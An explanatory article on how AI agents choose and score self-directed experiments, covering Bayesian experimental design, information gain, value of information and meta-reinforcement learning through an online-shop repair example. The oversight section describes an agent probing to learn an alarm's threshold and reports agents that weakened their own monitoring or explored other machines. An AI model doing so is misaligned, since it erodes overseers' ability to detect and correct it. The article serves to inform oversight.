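# AI agents that run their own experiments, and how to oversee them

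## What counts as an experiment by an AI agent

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. It reads files, runs commands, calls other software and sends messages, and each step depends on the result of the previous one. Most steps move the task forward, but the agent takes some to find something out. For example, it might query a database to see whether it is still working, or send two groups of customers to different versions of a page and compare how many in each group buy.

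An experiment by an agent is an action that the agent chooses at least partly to learn from its result. If no person specified the action, it is a self-directed experiment. The idea behind this definition comes from cognitive science, where David Kirsh and Paul Maglio in 1994 distinguished epistemic actions, which improve the basis for a later choice, from pragmatic actions, which advance the task itself. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) applies this distinction to language-model agents and illustrates it with a Rubik's Cube. Turning one face changes the puzzle, while rotating the whole cube only brings a hidden side into view.

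The words "at least partly" matter, because motives mix. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, sorted the actions of people and of language-model agents in ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In the agents' successful runs, 57.1% of actions pursued a goal, 11.9% collected information and 30.5% did both. A definition that admitted only purely informative actions would therefore miss about seven in ten of the actions that sought information. (A language model assigned these labels from the agents' published reasoning, and one author checked only 30 of them, so the rough proportions are safer than the decimals.)

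### A faulty checkout

Suppose an operator asks an AI agent to fix an online shop where some orders have failed at checkout since this morning. The agent can read logs, send test orders, change settings and restart servers.

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by rewarding what they do. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey, describes an agent that interacts with an environment, which here is the shop's software and everyone who uses it. At each step the agent receives an observation, updates an internal state and passes that state to its policy, the rule that picks the next action. A reward is a number that scores what happened, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards. A trainer might give the repair agent one point when orders go through again and subtract a little for every minute of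 outage.

The agent sees only observations of the shop, never its true condition, so the agent's internal state has to serve as a belief. Ideally, this belief assigns a probability to every explanation the agent has not ruled out, and those explanations make up the hypothesis space. Suppose there are three: a bad settings file released this morning (50%), a database that has run out of connections (30%), and a slow outside payment provider (20%). The agent sends a test order with a dummy in place of the provider, and the order succeeds. Such an order succeeds nine times in ten if the provider is at fault, and one time in ten under either of the other explanations.

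Bayes' rule multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the probability of that result under the explanation, then rescales so the total is one. The provider gets 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, the settings file 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and the database 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so the provider's probability rises from 20% to 69%. A test order that succeeded equally often under all three explanations would have left the probabilities unchanged, no matter how much work it took. An overseer can calculate beforehand how much uncertainty a test should remove (its expected information gain) and how much it should improve the repair (its value of information).

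The remaining terms concern cause and effect. Suppose a shop's logs show that orders fail more often when its server's memory is nearly full. The shop is busy half the time, and memory use is high during 90% of the busy time and 10% of the quiet time. Orders fail 20% of the time when the shop is busy and 2% when it is quiet, regardless of memory use. Someone who only reads the logs will find a failure rate of 18.2% when memory use is high and 3.8% when it is low, and may well buy more memory. Someone who forces memory use up or down by hand will find a failure rate of 11% either way.

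Setting a variable to a value and watching what follows is an intervention rather than an observation. Traffic is a confounder because it affects both memory and failures. With F for failure, M for memory and T for traffic, observation gives the sum over T of p(F | M, T) · p(T | M), while intervention gives the sum over T of p(F | M, T) · p(T), because memory no longer depends on traffic once it is set directly.

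If the shop records its traffic, the agent can compute the second sum from the logs without touching the servers. If it doesn't, the agent will in many cases have to actually intervene. Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, using the example of exercise, heart health and age. They trained small networks on puzzles of five linked variables, one of them hidden. Networks that could intervene did better than networks that could only observe, but only where the hidden variable confounded the answer.

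### What the definition leaves out

During training, many agents take some of their actions at random. The training algorithm may learn a good deal from such an action, but it is not an experiment, because its likely result played no part in the choice. Psychologists make the same distinction in people. *Learning the value of information and reward over time* gives the example of a customer in a Roman ice-cream shop who can order the vanilla they know they like or try the ginger. On one account of exploration, a customer who tries the ginger does so only because their choice process is noisy.

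*A causal role for right frontopolar cortex*, a study of human choice, uses a formula to distinguish random exploration from deliberate exploration. The probability of choosing the right-hand option is 1 / (1 + exp((ΔR + A·ΔI + B)/σ)). Here ΔR is the left option's advantage in expected reward, ΔI is +1 if the left option is more informative and −1 if the right one is, A is the weight given to information, B is a bias towards one side, and σ is noise. Someone with a large σ explores by choosing erratically, while someone with a large A gives up reward for information, as an experimenter does.

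An alert that reaches the agent whether or not the agent asked for it is passive observation, so it also falls outside the definition. Opening a log to see whether the database refused connections counts as an experiment, because the agent chose that action for its result. This definition is very broad, and some will think it too broad, but the breadth is useful because how much an action informs is separate from how much it disturbs. *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gather* (2013), a paper on automated planning, models the two separately. An inspection can provide information without changing anything, painting can change something without providing information, and some sensing does both.

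The hardest case to classify is an ordinary action that happens to teach the agent something. Suppose an agent restarts a shop's database because that will probably fix a fault with orders. Orders still fail, and the agent learns from this. To decide whether the restart was an experiment, we can use a test of intent that Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to produce the same outcome. Here the outcome is knowing whether the database is at fault, and we imagine that a harmless query was certain to reveal it. The agent restarted the database in order to learn if it would then send the query instead, and in order to fix the fault if it would still restart. The test also has a version for mixed motives, where several outcomes together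 give the agent its reason to act and no single one would be enough. A restart counts as an experiment if it is worthwhile only because it may fix the fault and will also settle a question.

### Why agents should experiment at all

An agent that never tests its beliefs will act on wrong ones, as studies of fault diagnosis show. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a catalogue of reasoning failures in cloud-service diagnosis, describes a model that blames high memory use and never considers the network or the disk. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on bugs in software spread over many machines, records a similar habit. When the first plausible piece of code is not the cause, agents tend to elaborate on it instead of reopening the search. Part of the problem is how engineers build agents. According to *Look Before You Leap* (2026), the usual loop ties every step to the task and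 sets aside no budget for resolving uncertainty.

Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, measured how often AI agents reached a correct diagnosis depending on what they tested. They gave seven language models, all since superseded, simulated organisms of 20 invented genes with one hidden fault. The agent could raise, lower or block genes, then had to name the fault and propose a treatment. In 108 of the 420 sessions the agent never disturbed the faulty component, and none of those sessions ended in a correct diagnosis. The diagnosis was correct in 4% of sessions where the agent disturbed the component in one direction only, and in 71% where it did so in both directions. Some of the 71% may reflect reverse causation, as Gogleva and colleagues note, because an agent that already suspects the right component will probably test it more thoroughly.

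Running the right test also often failed to produce the right diagnosis. In cases where evidence could distinguish the true fault from a rival, 91% of sessions produced that evidence before the diagnosis, but only 30% of those sessions diagnosed the fault correctly. The treatments often worked anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. For the shop, a checkout that works again is therefore poor evidence that the agent found the cause.

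Agents can do better when they test a plan before acting on it. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs a test before every action that would change something. The agent predicts what the action should achieve, lists specific ways it could be wrong, and then checks the list with read-only queries. On the 417 harder tasks of AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, this agent succeeded 84.7% of the time, compared with 58.4% for an agent that acts at once. A competing method that also sent read-only queries, but looked for support for the action, reached 63.5% in the same trial. Most of the gain seems to come from looking for evidence against the plan, and rather little from the queries themselves.

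### From reading to randomising

Those queries sit at the mild end of a scale that runs up to trials on the public. In the repair of the shop it looks like this:

| Step | What the repair agent does | What it can disturb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | Opens the error log, counts database connections | Privacy; the load on a struggling server |
| Asking | Messages the engineer who released the settings file | That person's time, and what they do next |
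| Probing | Sends a test order designed to draw a telling response | Any system that takes the order for a real one |
| Changing one thing | Restores yesterday's settings on one server | Every customer whom that server handles |
| Randomising across people | Sends a random half of customers through another payment provider | Customers who get the worse version without having chosen it |

The last row is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of a service and compares the results. YouTube has agents that run experiments. Randomising solves the confounder problem for people, as forcing the memory did for servers, because a coin toss doesn't depend on how busy the shop is or who is buying. A capable agent will therefore often have good reason to move up the scale, since the higher steps answer causal questions that the lower ones may leave open.

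The order is only a rule of thumb. Reading a customer's private messages can do more harm than changing a cache setting, and one heavy query can bring down a database that is already near capacity.

An experiment also has a target, which may be the environment (software, machines and data), users, or an evaluator (the person, program or model that tests, grades or monitors the agent). An agent experiments on users when, for example, it words an apology in two ways to see which one keeps more customers from leaving. Testing software usually doesn't change how it behaves afterwards, but testing people or other agents may. Liu and colleagues warn in their paper on epistemic action that probing another agent may alter the behaviour under study. One action can have more than one target. For example, a burst of failing test orders tests both a shop's software and the alarm that monitors the shop.

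### Questions that decide whether an experiment needs oversight

It matters who bears the consequences. A failed test order barely affects the operator, who asked for the repair, but an hour on a worse payment route harms customers, who had no part in that request. The customers are harmed whatever the agent intended. Similarly, in an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and, as a side effect he did not intend, destroys Alice's car.

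Experiments differ in how easily people can undo them. Restoring yesterday's settings file can take a minute, but reversing a card charge or recovering a deleted record can be much harder. People may also recognise an action as harmful only long afterwards, which is one reason Chan gives in *Visibility into AI Agents* for keeping logs of what agents do.

Another question is whether the agent disclosed the experiment. As Chan points out, outsiders may not know that they are dealing with an agent, and identifiers attached to agents would let them refuse or take precautions. An engineer who knows that a question comes from the repair agent can do either, unlike a customer who hasn't been told they are part of a comparison.

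An instruction to "repair the checkout" clearly authorises an agent to read the logs. It is doubtful that it also authorises the agent to assign customers to groups at random, and the agent should not resolve that doubt in its own favour.

One question to ask about an experiment is whether the knowledge gained helps the agent evade those who check it. Suppose the repair agent varies its rate of failing test orders and learns that the alarm sounds only when failures stay above 5% for ten minutes. The orders cost almost nothing, the agent can delete them, and the operator may have known about and approved a load test. But even after deleting the orders, the agent still knows how to avoid setting off the alarm. A bad answer to this question can outweigh good answers to all the others.

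### Why one action rarely settles intent

Under this definition, whether an action counts as an experiment depends on why the agent took it, and a single action seldom shows that. In an example from Liu and colleagues' ARC-AGI-3 study, someone who repeatedly pushes the same object in a video game could be experimenting, carrying out a solution or persisting in a mistake. The restarted database is equally ambiguous. What an agent can learn from an action also depends on what it already believed, which the command does not show.

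Ward's test depends on what the agent would have done in a situation that never arose. A tester with a copy of the agent can create that situation and see what it does, but an overseer with only one line of a log can't. One line is also not enough to estimate the information bonus A in the choice formula, which takes many choices. Even a long record may fit several explanations. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that many combinations of beliefs and goals can predict the same behaviour, and that there may be no fact about which of them a system has.

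Developers can struggle to tell what their own models are trying to do. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), checking single actions is no longer enough to track the aim of a long sequence, and one model explored other machines without good reason. OpenAI had no "satisfying explanation" when two agents weakened the monitoring around them in October 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

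*Before Agents Decide* proposes a fuller record of the decision the agent faced, the evidence before and after the action, and how the agent expected the evidence to change. This record is most useful if the agent writes down its expectation before seeing the result, though it is still the agent's own account. An overseer who must approve or refuse an experiment today does better to start with what it costs, whether it can be reversed and whether it is authorised, because people can check these without knowing the agent's motive.

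## Working out what an experiment is worth

The method for scoring an experiment before anyone runs it comes from optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics that looks for the most useful experiment. In their 1995 review, *Bayesian Experimental Design*, Chaloner and Verdinelli treat the problem as two decisions in a row. The experimenter chooses an experiment, sees the result, and then chooses what to do. The best experiment is the one that gives the whole sequence the best outcome on average, given what the experimenter believes at the start.

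### Hypotheses, a prior and a model of outcomes

Suppose orders are failing at the online shop again. The repair agent suspects the same three causes as before: the settings file (now with probability 0.4), the database (0.3) and the payment provider (0.2). It also suspects a memory leak in the checkout program (0.1). Exactly one of the four is responsible. These probabilities are the prior, which is what the agent believes before the experiment.

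A prior should come from past records when they exist. Chaloner and Verdinelli give the example of a University of Minnesota laboratory that had run 54 similar experiments on batches of one drug, usually with six doses and ten mice at each dose. The 54 estimates of the drug's potency show how much potency varies between batches, which the designer of the next experiment needs to know. A shop's log of past outages could serve the same purpose.

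The agent also needs a model of outcomes, which gives the probability of each result under each cause. It can choose between two tests. Test A loads the settings file on a server that no customer uses, and shows whether the file is at fault. Test B restarts the live checkout program in a diagnostic mode, and shows whether the fault lies inside the program (the settings or the leak) or outside it (the database or the provider). The restart cuts off anyone who is paying at that moment. We assume for now that neither test gives a wrong answer.

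Few real systems are this tidy, but the agent doesn't need a formula. According to *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023), it strictly needs only a program that can simulate hypotheses and results together. The agent must also decide what to learn about, such as the cause of the fault or whether tonight's orders will go through. This choice affects how the tests rank, because the best design for estimating one quantity may not be the best for predicting a later one.

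### Expected information gain

Entropy measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is. If θ is the cause, its entropy in bits is H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ). Entropy is zero when one cause is certain and two bits when four causes are equally likely. The repair agent's prior has an entropy of 1.846 bits.

In 1956 Lindley proposed measuring an experiment by how far it should reduce this number, using the entropy that Claude Shannon had introduced for communication. Lindley's stated aim was to gain knowledge about the world and not to reach decisions, a restriction that turns out to be important. If e is the experiment and y its result, the expected information gain is

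EIG(e) = H(θ) − average over y of H(θ | y, e).

Test A has a 0.4 chance of showing that the settings file is at fault, which would leave no uncertainty. It has a 0.6 chance of ruling the file out. The other causes would then have probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, with an entropy of 1.459 bits. The average uncertainty left is 0.6 × 1.459 = 0.875 bits, so test A has an EIG of 1.846 − 0.875 = 0.971 bits.

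The same quantity has a second form, which is usually easier to compute. Written out, EIG is the average of log p(θ | y, e) − log p(θ). By Bayes' rule, the ratio p(θ | y, e) / p(θ) equals p(y | θ, e) / p(y | e), so EIG is also the average of log p(y | θ, e) − log p(y | e). In terms of entropy,

EIG(e) = H(y | e) − average over θ of H(y | θ, e).

The first term is the agent's present uncertainty about the result, and the second is the uncertainty it would still have if it knew the cause. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, call the earlier form inferential and this one predictive. In the predictive form, an experiment is informative if its result is hard to guess now but would be easy to guess for someone who knew the cause. A coin toss is also hard to guess, but knowing why the orders fail would not make it easier, so its EIG is zero.

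If a test never errs, the second term is zero and EIG equals the entropy of the result. Test A's two results have probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, which again gives 0.971 bits. Test B's each have probability 0.5, which gives 1 bit. If each test is wrong 10% of the time, test A points to the settings file with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42, and the entropy of its result is 0.981 bits. Subtracting the 0.469 bits due to errors gives an EIG of about 0.512 bits. Test B's results are still equally likely, so its EIG is 1 − 0.469, or about 0.531 bits.

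Test B leads either way, but its lead is too small to justify restarting a live service. The same evidence might well support a prior of 0.45, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.15, in which case test A would lead by 0.993 bits to 0.971. An overseer who receives such a ranking should ask how much the probabilities would have to change to reverse it.

With two possible results, the calculation can be done by hand. It becomes hard when results are continuous or very numerous, because p(y | e) is an average over all hypotheses, and the agent must compute a new average for every simulated result. Rainforth and colleagues explain that the basic method, which puts one round of sampling inside another, is biased and converges slowly. By the rates they give, halving its typical error takes about eight times as much computation, compared with four times for ordinary sampling. Newer methods converge at the ordinary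 rate, some by training an approximation to p(y | e) and reusing it.

### Value of information

The repair agent's job is to get orders through. Suppose it can apply one fix, which works only if it matches the cause. Without any test, the best choice is to replace the settings file, which works with probability 0.4.

After test A, the agent replaces the file if the test finds the fault there. Otherwise it fixes the database, which is then at fault with probability 0.5. Its chance of success is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. After test B, the agent replaces the file if the test finds the fault inside the program, which works with probability 0.8, and fixes the database if the test finds it outside, which works with probability 0.6. Its chance of success is again 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. If each test gives the wrong result 10% of the time, the chance of success is 0.63 with either one.

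| Test | EIG, no errors | EIG, 10% errors | Chance that one fix works, no errors | Chance that one fix works, 10% errors | Interrupts customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | No |
| A | 0.971 bits | 0.512 bits | 0.70 | 0.63 | No |
| B | 1.000 bits | 0.531 bits | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes |

An agent that ranks tests by EIG alone will therefore interrupt customers for no practical benefit. The two tests are equally useful because both separate the two most likely causes, and when only one fix can be applied, no other difference in how they split the causes matters. Test B provides 0.029 more bits of information, but they don't improve the repair.

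Value of information puts this in a formula. Let U(d, θ) be the usefulness of decision d when the cause is θ. Then

VOI(e) = average over y of [max over d of E(U | y, e)] − max over d of E(U),

where E is the expected value under the agent's current beliefs. The maximum comes inside the average because the agent sees the result before it decides. For both tests VOI is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, measured in successful repairs, and the agent should then subtract whatever the test costs. Since test B costs more, test A wins.

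A different decision can reverse the ranking of the tests. If the agent has time to try two fixes, its chance of success without a test is 0.7. An error-free test A raises this to 0.9, because the two attempts still wouldn't cover the leak, while test B raises it to 1. Test B, the restart, is now worth choosing over test A if the extra resources it uses are worth less than a tenth of a successful repair. So an overseer can't judge an experiment's worth without knowing what the agent will be able to do afterwards.

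The two measures are more closely related than this example suggests. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* recounts that Lindley later fitted the 1956 measure into a general theory of decisions. DeGroot, in *Changes in Utility as Information*, argues that the distinction between measures based only on beliefs and those that also use the decision maker's preferences is less sharp than it seems. Suppose the agent's only decision is what probability to announce for each cause, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true cause. It maximizes its expected score by reporting its actual beliefs, and seeing an experiment's result first raises that expected score by exactly the EIG. EIG is therefore the value of information when the only decision is what beliefs to report under this scoring rule. It is a sensible target when nobody yet knows how the knowledge will be used, as in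 much of basic science, but that reason doesn't apply to a repair agent, whose results have a known use.

### Choosing a series of experiments

Agents seldom run only one test. The usual method is to pick the test with the highest expected information gain (EIG), run it, update the probabilities and repeat. Statisticians call this greedy or myopic design, because the agent chooses each test without considering later ones.

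Choosing the step with the highest immediate EIG can go badly wrong. Suppose the repair agent has time for two steps, and a third option is to turn on detailed tracing. Turning it on gives no information about the fault, so its EIG is zero, but the agent can then use its second step to read the trace, which shows the cause. A greedy agent runs test B first, then test A where that can help. Together the tests yield 1.361 bits, and a single fix then has a 0.8 chance of working. An agent that plans both steps turns on tracing, gets all 1.846 bits and always picks the right fix.

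*Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) gives an even simpler example. Someone must cut a line into three pieces that are as equal as possible. The best single cut is in the middle, but a second cut then leaves, at best, pieces of a half, a quarter and a quarter. Cutting at one third and two thirds makes all three pieces equal.

Choosing experiments by value of information can be just as short-sighted. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, consider a choice between an option known to succeed half the time and an uncertain one that succeeds either three quarters or one quarter of the time. Suppose the uncertain option has a 20% chance of being the better one. One success raises that to 43%, still below the 50% needed to justify switching, so a single trial has no value. Two successes in a row would raise it to 69%, which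 is enough. An agent that values only the next observation never tries the uncertain option, however long it has to benefit from the answer.

To plan ahead, the agent needs a score for a whole series of tests. It can't add up the EIG of each test, because the information from different tests overlaps. For tests A and B, the sum would be 1.971 bits, more than the 1.846 bits of uncertainty that exist. Mehta, Char and colleagues (2022) face this problem in navigation, where neighbouring points on a route give much the same information about the surroundings. In *Exploration via Planning for Information about the Optimal Trajectory*, they score the planned observations jointly.

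What the agent can add up is the gain from each test given the results before it. After test B, test A brings a further 0.361 bits on average, and the total is 1.361 in either order. Foster and colleagues prove the general rule. Let π be the policy that chooses each test from the results so far, and h the full history of tests and results. The total expected information gain is the average of

log p(h | θ, π) − log p(h | π).

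The proof uses the fact that the gain at each step is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. When the steps are added together, the intermediate entropies cancel and only the first and last remain, so one can judge a policy without working out what the agent believed along the way. *Variational Sequential Optimal Experimental Design using Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Dong and Huan, 2023) shows the equivalent for rewards. Rewarding an agent for information after every experiment gives the same expected total as rewarding it once at the end, for any policy, so the trainer can choose whichever is easier to learn from.

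### Deep Adaptive Design

Planning several steps ahead during an experiment is often too slow. Foster and colleagues give the example of an opinion survey that adapts its questions to each respondent, who won't wait minutes for the next one. Deep Adaptive Design does the planning in advance by training a neural network to choose the next experiment from the history so far. Each choice during the live experiment then takes only one quick pass through the network. This is called amortized design because the slow computation is done once, in training, and reused in every later experiment.

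Training happens entirely in simulation. The program draws a true answer θ₀ from the prior, and the network chooses a first experiment. The program simulates a result from the model of outcomes and feeds the result to the network, which then chooses the next experiment, and so on until the series is complete. The program then scores the history and adjusts the network to raise the average score.

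The obvious score is the total information above, but that includes p(h | π), the probability of the history averaged over every possible answer, which is usually impossible to compute. Foster and colleagues replace it with a comparison. The program draws L further answers θ₁ to θ_L from the prior to serve as decoys, and computes

log [ p(h | θ₀, π) / ( (1/(L+1)) · Σ p(h | θₗ, π) ) ], with the sum running from l = 0 to L.

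The score is high when the true answer explains the history much better than the decoys do, because the network chose experiments that distinguish between them. With L decoys, the ratio cannot exceed L + 1, because the true answer is included in the average. The score therefore cannot exceed 4 bits with 15 decoys, even if the experiments yielded 10 bits of information. On average, the score is a lower bound on the total information, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/L. Leaving the true answer out of the average gives an upper bound, so a tester can use the two scores to bracket the true figure.

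Foster and colleagues compared the method with others on three simulated problems. The first was to locate two hidden sources with 30 measurements, where each source's signal fades with the square of distance. The trained network searched in a spiral and then measured densely wherever the signal was strong. Its total information was between 10.9 and 12.4, compared with 8.8 to 9.1 for a greedy method that recalculated at every step. The network made all 30 choices in about a twentieth of a second, while the greedy method took two and a half hours. In a simulated survey of how people value delayed payments, the network scored about 5.0, compared with about 4.5 for a method designed for such surveys. On the third problem, estimating an infection rate from four observations, its lead over the greedy method was within the margin of error.

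Some of the advantage comes from looking ahead. In a version with one source on a line and two measurements, the best single measurement is at the centre, 0. The network first measured at about −0.4, which is slightly worse on its own, and then always searched to the right. Its total was higher than an exact greedy calculation's. Greedy methods are probably also at a disadvantage because they have to approximate the agent's beliefs at each step, and the errors affect every later choice.

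The original method would not suit the repair agent. It needs a formula for the probability of each result, experiments that can vary continuously, and results that don't depend on one another once the answer is known. The repair agent chooses from a short list, and a restart changes the system that the next test examines. Later work has relaxed some of these requirements. Shen and colleagues describe one successor that needs only simulated results and another that uses reinforcement learning to avoid differentiating the model. Developers have also begun to train language models to seek informative answers.

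The network also gives an overseer no stated reason to check, because it goes straight from history to experiment without outputting a belief. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) cites newer systems, ALINE and JADAI, that learn to infer the answer as well as to choose experiments. Such a system at least produces probabilities that a person can compare with the facts.

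### Trading information against lost reward

So far the agent has tested first and acted afterwards. Many agents have to do both at once, because every experiment takes up a turn that could have gone to useful work. Information-directed sampling, which Russo and Van Roy introduced, is a rule for this situation. Regret is the reward an agent gives up by not taking the best action, which it doesn't yet know. At each turn the agent chooses the action, or random mixture of actions, with the smallest value of

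(expected regret)² / (expected information about which action is best).

The ratio is the squared expected regret per bit of information, and squaring penalizes high-regret actions more heavily. Suppose the correct fix earns the repair agent 1 point and everything else earns 0. Either test gives up a full point, so the ratio is 1 / 0.971 = 1.03 for test A and 1 for test B. Replacing the settings file immediately has an expected regret of only 0.6, and the agent learns from whether it works exactly what it would have learned from an error-free test A. The ratio for this action is 0.36 / 0.971 = 0.37, the lowest of the three, so the agent should skip both tests and try the most likely fix.

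That holds only if a wrong fix does no damage. If a wrong fix loses a point, replacing the file has an expected regret of 1.2 and a ratio of 1.48, and testing is better. Test B is then slightly better than test A if the restart carries no penalty, but test A is better once that penalty exceeds about 1.5% of the value of a repair. An agent that used the right formula but set the restart penalty to zero would still disrupt the service.

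Information-directed sampling has the clearest advantage over simpler rules when a poor action reveals a lot. Russo and Van Roy give an example with K actions, exactly one of which gives a reward, and an extra action that never gives the highest reward but whose reward identifies the best action. Two popular methods, upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling, only take actions that might be the best. They never take the extra action and must eliminate the others one by one, so their losses grow with K. Information-directed sampling finds the best action by taking the extra action once.

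The rule also counts only information about which action is best, which discourages an agent from gathering information it doesn't need. In another of Russo and Van Roy's examples, a shop can show a customer any selection of its products, and the customer picks a favourite. Showing everything is always best, so the shop has nothing to learn about which selection to show. But an agent rewarded for information about the customer's tastes in general will hide the favourite to find out the second choice, then hide that one too. The customer gets worse recommendations while the agent learns a ranking that nobody needs. This is a strong argument for overseers of experiments on people to specify what information an agent is rewarded for collecting.

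Russo and Van Roy prove limits on the total regret, but they assume that actions don't alter the system, so turning on tracing would still score zero. Mehta and colleagues apply a related idea to settings where actions have lasting effects. Their agent plans a sequence of actions to learn about the best course of action for its task, and ignores the rest of the environment. On simulated control problems, some from plasma physics, it needed about half as many samples as strong rival exploration methods.

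### How the calculation fails

All of these methods assume that the hypothesis space includes the true cause. Suppose the shop's orders fail because a security certificate has expired, which is not among the four causes. Test A rules out the settings file, and test B places the fault outside the program. The agent is left with the database at 60% and the provider at 40%. Its entropy has fallen from 1.846 to 0.971 bits, so by its own measure it has learned a good deal, but it is now wrongly certain that the cause is either the database or the provider.

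A wrong model of outcomes can cause the same problem. Suppose the agent believes that test B errs 10% of the time, but the diagnostic mode is broken and reports "inside" or "outside" at random. The entropy of the agent's beliefs will still fall by 0.531 bits on average, although the result is unrelated to the fault. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) studies two common errors of this type, stray data points and mistaken assumptions about noise.

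Misspecification, where a model cannot match reality, is a worse problem for an experimenter than for someone analysing existing data. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) point out in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* that the experimenter relies on the model twice, first to choose the data and then to interpret them. Rainforth and colleagues give the example of a model that assumes a straight-line relationship. EIG is then always highest at the two ends of the range, whatever the prior, so if the true relationship is a curve, the agent never collects the measurements in the middle that would reveal it. More generally, an agent guided by EIG won't run a test whose result the model predicts with certainty, because that test has an EIG of zero, even though a surprising result would expose the model's error.

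Several methods partly correct for errors in the agent's model. Tang and colleagues add two terms to an experiment's score, favouring experiments that resemble the conditions in which people will use the answer and data that counter the model's likely bias. In their trials, this did better than seeking informative data alone. Abdulsamad and colleagues instead plan for the worst case within a set distance of the model, which makes the agent update its beliefs more cautiously. The agent raises the probability of each result to a power α between 0 and 1. With α at one half, evidence that favours a cause by 9 to 1 counts as only 3 to 1. Someone still has to choose α, and so decide how far to trust the model, before seeing how it performs. As a simpler precaution, the agent can reserve some probability for "none of these" and occasionally run a test whose result it thinks it already knows.

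Estimates of an experiment's worth often leave out its costs too. *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) describes the usual convention, in which statisticians choose the experiment with the most information and ignore its costs. The mathematics doesn't require them to leave costs out. Chaloner and Verdinelli discuss designs with a fixed total budget and a different price for each observation, and Shen and colleagues note that a trainer can include a cost for each experiment in the reward.

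It is harder to make sure that the costs include those borne by other people. Suppose a working checkout is worth £1,000 to the operator and the agent has time for two fixes. Test A is then worth £200, and test B is worth £300 before counting the cost of the restart it requires. The restart interrupts 200 customers, and the operator expects to lose £20 in sales, which leaves test B ahead at £280. But if each customer would have paid £1 to avoid the interruption, the operator has left out £200 of the £220 total cost, and test B is worth only £80, less than test A.

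It may not make sense to put a number on some of these drawbacks. Chaloner and Verdinelli observe that the choice of treatments is a central ethical issue in a clinical trial, and that the question of whether a placebo is acceptable doesn't arise when comparing fertilisers. They don't expect mathematics to settle every part of a design. An agent's overseer can rule out some experiments before the agent scores any, or add limits on harm to the objective. In either case, someone other than the agent should supply the figures for harm.

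## Training an agent to experiment on unfamiliar tasks

The methods in the previous section require someone to list the possible answers and simulate the results each would produce. For many jobs, nobody can do this. In meta-reinforcement learning, a trainer instead has an agent practise on many related tasks, each with something hidden from the agent, and rewards it for how well it does them. The agent learns how to learn, which includes choosing what to find out.

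*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot chef. Every kitchen has a different layout, so a robot that trains in a great many kitchens has to learn how to find things, whereas it could memorise where they are if it trained in only one.

### How the training works

For an agent that repairs online shops, training would go like this:

1. A program draws a fault at random from the task distribution and builds a simulated shop with that fault. It doesn't tell the agent which fault it drew.
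2. The agent acts for a number of steps. It keeps a memory of what it did and what happened, either in the internal state of its network or as a transcript that it rereads. Its weights stay fixed.
3. The program rewards the agent for orders that go through, and for nothing else.
4. After a batch of such trials, the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that whatever led to high reward becomes more likely. The program then clears the agent's memory and draws new faults.

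Researchers call step 4 the outer loop and the learning in memory during step 2 the inner loop. The outer loop is slow and may take millions of steps, while the inner loop is fast and still works after training ends and the weights stop changing.

A trial may contain several episodes, or attempts at the same task, and the trainer decides which of them count. Beck and colleagues write the objective as the average, over tasks, of the total reward from episode K to the end of the trial. If K is zero, every attempt counts. If K is larger, the earlier attempts don't count, and Beck and colleagues point out that this encourages the agent to take more risks. An agent that crashed simulated shops during those early attempts lost no reward for it, so a trainer shouldn't expect the agent to be careful in its first hour on a real one.

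### Why information pays only later

Why would step 3 produce an agent that experiments, when it gives no reward for information? Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, treat the task as the one thing the agent can't see. Let w be the task, x the visible situation, a an action and r a reward. After some experience, the agent's belief about the task should be

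b(w) ∝ p(w) · product over past steps of p(r, x′ | x, a, w),

where p(w) is how often the task comes up in training and x′ is the situation that followed each action. The best action depends only on x and b, so the agent can forget the rest of its history. This is the Bayes-adaptive view. Each action changes the situation and the belief together, and a good agent plans for both.

With t steps left, the most reward the agent can expect is

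V_t(x, b) = max over a of { E[r] + E[V_{t−1}(x′, b′)] },

where b′ is the belief after seeing the result. The first term is immediate reward, and learning something doesn't raise it. Information matters only through b′, in the second term. On the last step there is no second term, so information is worthless.

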